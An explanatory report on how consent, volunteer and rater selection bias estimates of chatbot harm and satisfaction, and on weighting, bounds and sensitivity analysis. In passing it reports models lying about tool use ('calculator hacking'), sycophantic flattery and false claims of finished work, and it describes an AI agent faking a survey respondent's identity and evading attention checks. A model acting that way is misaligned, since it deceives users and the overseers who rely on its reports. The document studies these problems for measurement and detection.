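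If someone who has opted out of training gives a ChatGPT reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. The training data from these users is therefore limited to conversations in which they felt strongly enough about a reply to rate it.

Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer doesn't keep the text of their conversations. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but it can approve customers for zero retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company does not keep API conversations by default, except those with its most capable models, which it keeps for 30 days. When a developer doesn't keep conversations, it can't search them later for newly discovered kinds of failure.

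### Estimating failure rates before a release

OpenAI uses shared conversations to predict how an unreleased model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using a tool. The percentage of replies with each problem was the forecast of how often the released model would show it.

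The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex, OpenAI's own employees and any conversation with an attached file. These exclusions removed many of the people who use AI for confidential or professional work.

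When the rate of a problem changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. It was less impressive for GPT-5.4, where assuming no change did about as well overall. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which they think they can fix.

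These checks cannot detect consent bias, because the forecasts and the actual rates both came from users who share their data. A forecast could be perfectly accurate for these users but still be wrong for those who don't share. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent the filtered traffic.

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 1 of every 10,000 shared conversations and 5 of every 10,000 unshared ones, and that users share 60% of their conversations. The true rate per 10,000 is:

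0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6

A developer that examines only the shared conversations measures a rate of 1 per 10,000. In 1.3 million shared conversations, it would find about 130 cases. The usual margin of error would range from about 0.8 to 1.2 per 10,000, so the estimate would look precise even though it missed most of the problem.

The developer would have to multiply its measured rate by the factor in the next table to get the true rate. The factor depends on how much people share and on how common the harm is in unshared conversations compared with shared ones.

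| Share of conversations available | Half as common | Twice as common | Five times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Whether private conversations are worse than shared ones probably depends on the harm. People may open a temporary chat because they want to discuss an illness, a crime or an affair, which could make some harms more common there. Unhealthy emotional reliance on a chatbot may be rarer in business accounts, in which case leaving them out makes the rate look too high. False claims about finished work may be more common in those accounts, because businesses give AI agents long tasks.

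Consent bias can distort comparisons between models less than it distorts the rates themselves. If a new version halves the rate of harm in both shared and private conversations, the measured rate falls from 1 to 0.5 and the true rate from 2.6 to 1.3, so the developer correctly reports a halving. The comparison would be wrong if the new version improved on everyday questions but got worse on the medical questions that people keep private.

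OpenAI also searches shared conversations for signs that a user is becoming unhappy. It reports that these conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. This method helps find failures that annoy people, but it would be much less useful for finding flattery like that of the April 2025 update, which many users enjoyed.

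### Summaries that nobody has to read

*Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's main tool for studying usage. AI models extract the topic of each conversation, group similar conversations and summarize each group, so that staff don't have to read the conversations. The first study covered one million conversations from Free and Pro users.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations, and METR studied about 250,000 from Claude Code. Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and for Claude Code it sampled only people who had opted in to letting it use their data. The METR sample therefore leaves out developers whose employers pay for a business account, who may well use Claude Code differently from people with personal subscriptions.

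Summaries also hide rare events. To protect privacy, the system drops groups with too few conversations, for example fewer than 50. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, so a group made up only of those cases would be dropped. This rule doesn't fully protect privacy either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details of invented medical chats from a local copy of the system.

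### Free access in return for consent

Outside researchers rarely get access to a company's conversations, so many use WildChat. The Allen Institute for AI let people use ChatGPT models for free on a public website if they agreed to let it publish their conversations. Users didn't need an account. *WildChat* (2024) describes the first million or so conversations, from which the institute removed personal information.

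*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that users who shared their conversations had to consent twice, and suggests why they might be unusual. Some may have been unable to afford a subscription or have lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned. Others may have wanted to see how far they could push a model with explicit or prohibited requests.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By about September 2024, 55% of WildChat tasks involved generating text, compared with 12% on Copilot, while simple factual questions made up 17% of tasks on WildChat and 49% on Copilot. WildChat conversations most resembled those of the heaviest Copilot users, and many WildChat requests looked automated and used identical templates. Some of the difference must come from the products themselves, since Copilot was attached to a search engine,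 but it would be rash to treat WildChat users as typical.

The omissions matter more for safety research. A later version of WildChat has 4.8 million conversations, but *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public release contains only those not flagged as toxic. WildChat may have attracted people with prohibited requests, and this filtering removes many of the conversations in which they made them.

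WildChat is still useful for forecasting. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations, and the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had thought that voluntarily shared chats might miss sensitive uses, and they call the accuracy surprising in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The errors were about 37 times larger for failures linked to AI agents than for other failures, as might be expected when about two thirds of WildChat conversations have at most two user messages.

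The test shows that WildChat roughly predicts failure rates in ChatGPT conversations whose users share their data, but not that either set of conversations resembles the ones people keep private.

Researchers can also ask people to donate their existing logs. ChatGPT users can export their data from personal accounts, but they can't do this by themselves from Business or Enterprise accounts. WildChat users agreed to share their conversations before typing anything, so they could avoid embarrassing subjects or take them elsewhere, whereas donors decide afterwards, knowing what the logs contain. Donated conversations should therefore be more natural, but people can delete the ones they regret, and someone who was persuaded by a chatbot to make a bad decision may not donate at all.

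### Who votes on model-comparison sites

On sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors put the same question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. Developers often cite the resulting rankings. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) object in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that the voters are anonymous and self-selected, a problem separate from developers' choices about which models to submit.

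If groups of people prefer different models, the mix of voters can decide the winner. Suppose 60% of younger adults prefer model A to model B, but only 45% of older adults do. On a site where 80% of voters are younger, A wins with 57% of the vote. In a population where 30% of adults are younger, it would get 49.5% and narrowly lose. (These numbers are invented.)

Petrova and colleagues at Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, ran a comparison called HUMAINE with quotas for age, ethnicity and political affiliation. It covered 28 models and 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose a topic, exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models at once, then compared the models.

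Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second in the younger group to tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among older people in both countries, so a different mix of voters would not necessarily have changed which model came first.

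The study shows that the mix of voters can change a ranking, but it did not compare its results with votes from Chatbot Arena, so it does not show how wrong that site's rankings are. Its participants had also signed up with Prolific and agreed to talk to chatbots for £9 an hour. A quota can supply enough people over 55, but they may be much more comfortable with computers than others their age.

These votes would be a poor measure of safety even with better recruitment. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was the overall winner. Most had probably never asked the models anything that would expose a difference in safety.

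### Raters who skip the difficult cases

Developers also pay people to judge individual replies, and the raters' choice of which replies to judge can bias the results. Suppose a company wants ratings for 1,000 replies, 900 on ordinary subjects and 100 on sensitive ones such as self-harm. If raters judged everything, they would call 2% of the ordinary replies and 30% of the sensitive ones unsafe, or 48 in total. But they complete 95% of the ordinary ratings and only half of the sensitive ones. The company then has 905 ratings, about 32 of which are "unsafe".

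| | Replies rated | Rated unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply rated | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |
| Raters may skip | 905 | 32 | 3.5% |

If raters skip sensitive replies at random, the company can correct the error by weighting the ratings it has. That won't work if raters skip the most disturbing of those replies.

Guerdan and colleagues point out that some widely used methods for combining human and AI ratings assume that whether a rating is completed does not depend on the rater or the text. In their simulations, these methods gave confidence intervals that often missed the true value when that assumption was false. They propose an estimator that corrects for both who rates and what they skip. They also count ratings as missing when a company excludes the rater for failing attention checks. Such exclusions could introduce their own bias if, for example, tired or older raters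 fail more often.

### The case for leaving conversations private

A better estimate of harm may not be worth the loss of privacy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that requiring customers to let a provider keep their data conflicts with many organisations' duties to protect financial, medical and other confidential records. Wider access to conversations could also fail to improve the estimate, because users who knew that staff might read everything could say less, like the patients who withhold information from health workers, or move to a model on their own computer that no company monitors.

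Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a company can miss serious misuse if it checks each interaction separately and then deletes it, because attackers may spread their work over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore required 30-day retention when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can use its Fable models without retention while it introduces an alternative.

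In that alternative, automated systems check data that stays in the customer's own storage and send alerts to the customer's staff. OpenAI is introducing a similar system, but OpenAI will also receive the category and severity of each alert, without the text.

Privacy is a strong reason not to read people's conversations, but it doesn't justify presenting a rate from shared conversations as the rate for everyone, especially when a developer can estimate the difference without reading private text. The developer can first count the conversations in each excluded group. Where its terms allow, it can then run the same classifier on shared and unshared conversations and keep only the totals.

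Suppose the classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. With the harm rates from the earlier example, it would flag about 10.8 of every 10,000 shared conversations and 14.0 of every 10,000 unshared ones. Most of these are false alarms, but they largely cancel out in the comparison:

gap in harm = difference in flag rates / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = 3.2 / (0.8 − 0.001) ≈ 4 per 10,000

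This recovers the true gap between 1 and 5, but only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups. If it wrongly flagged 0.15% of harmless private conversations, perhaps because more of them are about medicine, that alone would add about 5 flags per 10,000, more than the gap the developer is trying to measure. The developer could partly check for this by having people review flagged medical conversations that users have shared. The method also works only for harms that a classifier has already been trained to recognise.

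## Weighting a volunteer sample to resemble the population

Ratings from a million volunteers are usually easier for an AI company to collect than ratings from a thousand randomly chosen users, but they may give a worse estimate. Even a weak correlation between volunteering and the rating a user gives can cause a larger error than chance would in a small random sample. Weighting can remove some of this bias if the company knows which characteristics cause it.

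### Why a large sample doesn't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expresses the error of a sample average as the product of three numbers:

error = correlation between taking part and the answer × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × standard deviation of the answers

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample. The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero if people with different answers are equally likely to take part. The standard deviation measures how much answers vary across the population. The result is always the same as that of the earlier formula for the bias in an average, but this version makes it possible to compare a volunteer sample with a random one. A volunteer sample is about as accurate as a random sample of this size:

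equivalent random sample ≈ *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / correlation²

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, exactly half of whom are satisfied, and one million of them answer a survey.

| Correlation | Satisfied users who answer | Other users who answer | Survey result | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.05% | 0.95% | 52.5% satisfied | About 400 people |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 75% satisfied | About 4 people |

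In the top row, satisfied users are only slightly more likely to answer than the others, but the result is 2.5 percentage points too high. The usual margin of error for a million answers is 0.1 points, so the company would be very confident in a wrong figure. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this problem, in which more data makes people more confident in a biased result.

The formula for the size of the equivalent random sample uses the fraction of users who answer, not the number. If the chatbot grew to a billion users and ten million of them answered, the survey would still be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400 users, assuming a correlation of 0.005.

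The company can't calculate the correlation from its own survey, because everyone in the data took part. Meng estimated it for the 2016 US presidential election by comparing a large survey with the election result. The correlation between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, a survey of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, is about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

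Size does help when a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares a random survey that invites 1% of people and gets a 60% response with records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the smaller error unless the correlation between being included and the outcome being measured is more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. If the records cover only half the population, that figure falls to about 13. So for questions that usage logs can answer, a company with logs for 80% of its accounts may do better to use them than a survey.

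### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Researchers can rarely check a survey's estimate against the true figure, but they could for US surveys about COVID-19 vaccination because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received at least one dose.

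| Survey | Typical number of answers | Error in May 2021 | Weighted by education and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | No |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points | Yes |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 points | Yes |

In April the Delphi–Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been. The CDC's count may be slightly off, but even if it were off by 5%, the survey's estimate would still be at least 14 points too high.

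Poor weighting explains part of the error. The Delphi–Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not for education. Adults with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of the population but 21% of the survey's weighted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census survey adjusted for education and race and was still wrong by more than 10 percentage points in late May.

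Recruitment seems to have mattered more. Axios–Ipsos used a panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, and Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of this survey using only age and gender, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Delphi–Facebook estimate for the same period. However, two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC's figure, so a small sample does not guarantee accuracy.

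The two large surveys also overstated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 in May. So a company that tracks satisfaction through a volunteer survey can't assume that the bias stays constant and cancels out when it compares months.

Raising the response rate does not reliably reduce bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a 2008 review by Groves and Peytcheva of 59 studies, which found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. It also reports a comparison of two surveys, one with a 25% response rate and a more rigorous one with 50%. Their results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven.

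### Calculating the weights

The council in the earlier example had data on 200 of its 1,000 caseworkers. Their trust in the chatbot averaged 7 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for the whole staff. Suppose the council also knows, from a compulsory training form, how much each employee had used AI before the pilot.

| Earlier use of AI | All staff | In the data | Weight | Participants' average trust |
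|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 300 (30%) | 120 (60%) | 0.5 | 8 |
| Occasional | 300 (30%) | 60 (30%) | 1 | 6 |
| None | 400 (40%) | 20 (10%) | 4 | 4 |

The simplest correction is post-stratification. The council divides each group's share of the staff by its share of the data to get a weight. Regular users make up 30% of the staff and 60% of the data, so each counts as half a person. The corrected average uses the staff's shares:

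0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8

The correction costs precision, because 40% of the result now depends on 20 people. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted answers that would be as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 200² / 410 ≈ 98

This number reflects only the extra chance variation that unequal weights cause. Meng's equivalent random sample size also accounts for bias, so it can be far smaller.

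Post-stratification requires the number of staff in every combination of characteristics. If the council has separate totals for AI use and for caseload but doesn't know how many staff combine, for example, no AI use with a heavy caseload, it can use raking instead. The council first weights the data to match the totals for AI use. Suppose people with heavy caseloads then make up 25% of the weighted data but 50% of the staff. The council doubles their weights and multiplies everyone else's by two thirds. This changes the AI use totals in the weighted data, so the council corrects AI use again, then caseload, and repeats until both match. Even then, the combinations can be wrong. Staff who have a heavy caseload and have never used AI might still be too rare in the weighted data.

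Inverse-probability weighting gives each person a weight of 1 divided by their chance of being in the data. In the example, that chance is 40% for regular users, 20% for occasional users and 5% for people who had never used AI, so the weights are 2.5, 5 and 20. These are in the same proportions as the earlier weights, so they produce the same average of 5.8. The method is more useful when there are many characteristics or when some of them, such as years of service, take many values. The council can then estimate each person's chance with a statistical model, much as researchers did when they reweighted UK Biobank.

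This method is risky because people with a small chance of volunteering get very large weights. If the model estimates someone's chance at 0.5% when it is really 1%, that person counts as 200 people instead of 100. Meng notes that these estimators are extremely sensitive to such errors, and that nobody knows the true chances in a dataset of volunteers. Researchers often cap the largest weights, which makes the result more stable but leaves some of the imbalance.

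Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, deals with groups that are too small to analyse separately. If the council used three levels of AI experience, two of caseload, four of service and five grades, there would be 120 combinations and only 200 participants. MRP has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts trust from these characteristics, and let small groups borrow information from similar ones.
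2. Use the model to predict the average trust in each of the 120 groups, including any that nobody in the data belongs to.
3. Average the predictions according to how many staff are in each group.

Suppose two participants in one group average 9, but answers from similar groups suggest 4. The model might give the pair's own answers a weight of 20%, so the group's estimate would be 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Two unusual people then have less influence than under post-stratification. Bradley and colleagues say methods that borrow information like this can perform better when the data are few but of high quality. They consider it an open question whether a small, good survey analysed with such methods would give better detailed local estimates than a large, biased one.

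### The assumption behind the weights

All four methods assume that participants resemble the missing people in their group. In the example they don't, so weighting removes only half of the error, giving an average of 5.8 when the true staff average is 4.6. The next table shows where the remaining error comes from.

| Earlier use of AI | Participants' average trust | Average for everyone in the group |
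|---|---|---|
| Regular | 8 | 7 |
| Occasional | 6 | 5 |
| None | 4 | 2.5 |
| Whole staff (weighted) | 5.8 | 4.6 |

Enthusiasm could cause this pattern. Keen staff were more likely to join at every level of experience, and the training form had no question about enthusiasm. The council sees only the column for participants, so it couldn't detect the remaining error from its own data.

The National Research Council describes a US survey on adult education in which women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting by sex solved the problem. It also describes surveys about volunteering, which exaggerate how common volunteer work is because people who do it are more likely to respond. The usual weighting can't remove this bias because the difference in response persists within demographic groups. AI pilots that recruit volunteers probably resemble the volunteering surveys more than the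 education one, since interest in AI affects both who joins and what they report.

Weighting can make an estimate worse when the people given the largest weights are the least typical of their group. Suppose the 20 participants who had never used AI joined because they were unusually curious, and their trust averages 9 instead of 4. The unweighted average is then 7.5, but the council's weighted average is 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.8, which is further from the true average.

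A useful weighting variable is related to both whether people take part and how they answer. Age might be much more useful for a survey about chatbots than for one about office hours. The council would probably gain more from asking all staff one question about their interest in AI before announcing the pilot than from adding several details from personnel files. If it asked only the volunteers, it couldn't weight by the answers, because it wouldn't know how common each level of interest was among all staff.

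### From averages to trial effects

The council can use the same weights to estimate how much time the chatbot would save the whole staff. The 200 caseworkers in the analysis saved 10 minutes a letter on average. Suppose random assignment worked within each group, and the saving was 12 minutes for regular AI users, 8 for occasional users and 4 for people who had never used AI. The estimate for the whole staff is:

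0.3 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 minutes

Here the council needs to weight only by characteristics that change the size of the saving.

*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) covers three ways of doing this:

- Outcome modelling predicts each person's result with and without the treatment, then averages the difference over the target population.
- Inverse-odds weighting gives more weight to trial participants who resemble people outside the trial.
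- Doubly robust estimation combines the two and can be right even if one of them is wrong.

The right weights depend on whom the claim covers. To estimate the effect for the entire staff, including the participants, the council divides 1 by each person's chance *p* of being in the trial data. *Data integration in causal inference* gives this formula and cites Cole and Stuart, and Dahabreh and colleagues, among those who developed or used the method. To estimate the effect for only the 800 people outside, the weight is the inverse odds:

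weight = (1 − *p*) / *p*

These weights are 1.5, 4 and 19 for the three groups, and the estimated saving outside the data is 7.0 minutes. This agrees with the earlier formula for a population effect, since 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7.0 = 7.6.

Researchers often have a separate survey of the target population but can't tell which respondents were also in the trial. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* explains that they can then stack the two datasets, fit a model that predicts which dataset each person came from, and weight the trial participants by the resulting odds.

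*Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* applied inverse-odds weights to a trial in Zambia and South Africa, using national surveys to describe the population. The researchers multiplied these weights by others that accounted for dropout. Researchers running an AI trial could correct for both entry and dropout this way if they recorded the characteristics that affect each.

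Extreme weights are a problem here too. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control* reweighted a trial in older adults to resemble ordinary patients, and truncated any estimated chance of being in the trial that fell below 1%. In the council's trial, 40% of the estimate depends on 20 people who had never used AI. If half of them wrote by hand, that part of the estimate compares ten people with ten others.

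### Groups missing from the trial

According to *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations*, several past HIV trials included relatively few African American and Hispanic women and relatively few patients over 40. Researchers can give those patients more weight, but they can't do that for a group with no participants, such as jobcentre staff in the Department for Work and Pensions' Copilot trial.

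The most defensible response is to narrow the claim. *Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (2017) does this by extending results only to people who were eligible for the trial. If nobody without AI experience had joined the council's pilot, the council could still estimate a 10-minute saving for the 600 staff with some experience and say that it has no estimate for the other 400.

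The council could instead extrapolate. Savings fall from 12 minutes among regular users to 8 among occasional users, so the same pattern would give 4 for people who had never used AI. That is right in this example, but a pilot without those people could not have confirmed it. They might have saved more because everything about the tool was new to them, or lost time learning to use it. MRP has the same weakness when it predicts the average for an empty group, and the problem can be easy to miss because the output includes a figure for every group.

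Recruiting even a few people from the missing group would be better than extrapolating, although the estimate for them would be imprecise.

### Combining human and AI ratings

Companies that evaluate chatbots have another possible source of information about missing people, which is to ask an AI model to rate replies as those people might. Guerdan and colleagues propose using such simulated ratings to improve the correction, without assuming that they are accurate. Their method starts with three kinds of data:

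- Human ratings from the available raters, with each rater's characteristics and the text they judged. Some ratings are missing.
- A sample of the raters and texts in the target population, without human ratings.
- An AI model's rating for every case in both datasets, produced by telling the model to answer as a person with the given characteristics.

The researchers train a second model to predict human ratings from the characteristics, the text and the AI's rating. They also calculate a weight for each completed human rating. The weight is larger if that kind of rater and text is more common in the target population, and larger again if such raters often skip such texts. For instance, a combination that is twice as common in the target population and that raters complete half the time gets a weight of 2 / 0.5 = 4. The estimate is then:

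estimate = average predicted rating in the target population + weighted average of (human rating − predicted rating)

Suppose the model predicts an average safety rating of 3.2 out of 4 among a chatbot's users. Where human ratings exist, their weighted average is 0.3 lower than that of the model's predictions. The corrected estimate is 3.2 − 0.3 = 2.9.

This estimator is doubly robust. If the predictions are right, the human ratings differ from them only by chance, so the second term is close to zero even with poor weights. If the weights are right, the second term measures how far off the predictions are in the target population and corrects for it. With large samples, the predictions can be fairly poor if the weights are good enough, and vice versa.

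Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first was artificial. The second used 1,000 real conversations from PRISM, but GPT-5 simulated the human ratings. The third, DICES, had real human ratings, some of which the researchers hid to imitate raters who skip or drop out. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average across all the conditions they tried, which should be about 95% of the time for a good method.

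| Method | Artificial data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| AI ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| RePPI, which combines human and AI ratings without correcting for selection | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust method | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The doubly robust method was clearly the best, but on the most realistic dataset its intervals contained the true value 86% of the time instead of 95%. That result used a technique that estimates each weight directly. With the more traditional approach, which estimates the two parts of the weight separately and divides one by the other, the intervals contained the true value only 32% of the time on DICES.

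Weighting alone gave an average error of 25 points on PRISM's 100-point scale, compared with 1.3 for the uncorrected human ratings. Text varies in so many ways that some replies seem to have had almost no chance of being sampled, and these get huge weights.

The method also depends on the quality of the AI ratings. In tests with deliberately distorted ratings, its intervals were reliable on PRISM and DICES when those ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with human ratings. On DICES, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 and GPT-4o mini's had 0.23. However, some real models did about as well as distorted ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

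The method still assumes that raters with the same recorded characteristics would judge the same text alike in both populations. If people who volunteer to rate chatbots are more tolerant of bad advice than others of the same age, education and background, their ratings will be too favourable, and so will the predictions of a model trained on them. Weighting by those characteristics will not correct this bias. A doubly robust method gives researchers two chances to model the recorded differences correctly, but it does not protect against unrecorded ones.

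### Answers from people who don't exist

The participants discussed so far were real people who described themselves truthfully. Online surveys also attract people who lie about themselves to earn money, and now AI agents that fill in surveys for them. Before AI agents became a concern, psychologist Litman found a global industry of people who shared advice on getting into paid surveys and traded worker accounts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Many suspected bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English.

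Weighting can amplify false answers. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 people online about asking chatbots for medical advice. People over 65 are 20% of the population but only 50 of the respondents, so each gets a weight of 4. If 20 of those 50 are false, they make up 2% of the respondents and 8% of the weighted sample. If 10% of the real older people have asked for medical advice but every false respondent says yes, the figure for the group rises from 10% to 46%, and the overall estimate rises by about 7 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

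In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person. The agent remembered its earlier answers, adjusted its writing to that person's education and passed almost all the standard checks for inattentive respondents. Westwood also showed that such an agent could guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it.

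That shows it can happen, but not how often. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent that can complete one survey may not be able to keep up a false identity on a platform that monitors its members over time. They also distinguish autonomous agents from people who use AI to help with their answers. One author works for Prolific, which supplied participants for the HUMAINE comparison of chatbots, and another used to advise the company.

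The best evidence on how common AI agents are comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents, then kept the five tests that many agents but almost no humans failed. Of the people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, while the commercial agents with simple instructions always did.

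The failure rate on seven online platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the rate among people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted their answers. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1.

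A study funded by Prolific found less contamination. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detection tool. But both studies found a large problem on Mechanical Turk and little sign of one on Prolific, so the choice of platform matters.

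People who get help from AI are harder to detect, and may be more common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. This suggests that some of the written answers were not entirely the participants' own, though it doesn't prove that they used AI.

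False answers can change a result considerably. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

Researchers therefore need to remove false respondents before they calculate weights. But badly chosen detection tests exclude real people, just as attention checks do. More than 16% of the people tested in person failed some of the tests that Zhang and colleagues rejected.

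## Designs and bounds for differences nobody measured

Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how keen the council's staff were on AI. Researchers can still calculate how large the resulting error could be. They can also recruit people in ways that reveal something about those who stay out.

### Worst-case bounds

The simplest calculation, which the economist Charles Manski proposed in 1989, assumes nothing about the people who are missing. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they might all have said no or all have said yes:

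lowest possible share = response rate × share among respondents

highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − response rate)

In the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot pilot, 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary, and 72% of those were satisfied. The share of all licence holders who were satisfied lies between about 23% (0.32 × 72%), if none of the other 68% were satisfied, and 91%, if all of them were. Respondents who skipped the question count as not satisfied here. If they are treated as missing instead, the upper limit rises to 97%.

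The range of possible values is as wide as the share of people who didn't respond, so a larger survey with the same response rate doesn't narrow it. Weighting doesn't narrow it either, because respondents' ages and jobs don't limit what nonrespondents might think.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply this reasoning to a New York Times/Siena College election poll in which about 1.4% of the voters called took part. Among respondents who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a usual margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the other 98.6% of voters, the estimate becomes 50.1%, and the margin grows to 49.3 points when it includes the largest possible bias. If Trump's support among those voters is assumed to be between 30% and 70%, the margin falls to 19.7 points.

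A range from 23% to 91% is too wide to guide a decision about Copilot, but narrowing it requires an assumption that others can dispute. According to Microsoft's records, 67% of licence holders used Copilot in the main diary week. If none of the others were satisfied with it, at most 67% of licence holders were satisfied.

Respondents were 32% of licence holders, so at least 35% of licence holders used Copilot that week but returned no diary. If we also assume that at least half of those users were satisfied, the lower limit rises from 23% to about 41%.

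The first assumption is fairly safe, although some people may have liked Copilot but had no use for it that week. The second is more of a judgement. It allows users who returned no diary to be much less satisfied than the respondents, but a critic could argue that they were even less satisfied than that. Without the second assumption, the range is 23% to 67%.

### How different the missing people would have to be

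Sensitivity analysis starts from a conclusion and asks how different the non-participants would have to be to overturn it:

tipping point = (threshold − share inside × result inside) / share outside

Suppose the department wanted to claim that most licence holders were satisfied. The threshold is 50%, so the tipping point is (50 − 0.32 × 72) / 0.68, or about 40%. The claim is true if more than about 40% of the non-respondents were satisfied. The next table shows the tipping point at other response rates, with 72% of respondents satisfied.

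| Response rate | The claim fails if satisfaction among non-respondents is below |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49.6% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 32% | 40% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% or more | Nothing could overturn it |

To check whether the 40% is plausible, suppose that people who didn't use Copilot in the diary week were not satisfied, that every respondent did use it, and that users who returned no diary were as satisfied as respondents. Total satisfaction would then be 23% + 0.72 × 35%, or about 48%. The claim could therefore be false even if non-respondents who used Copilot were as satisfied as respondents.

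The election poll's tipping point is close to its result. Trump's lead over Biden disappears if his support was about 4.5 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents.

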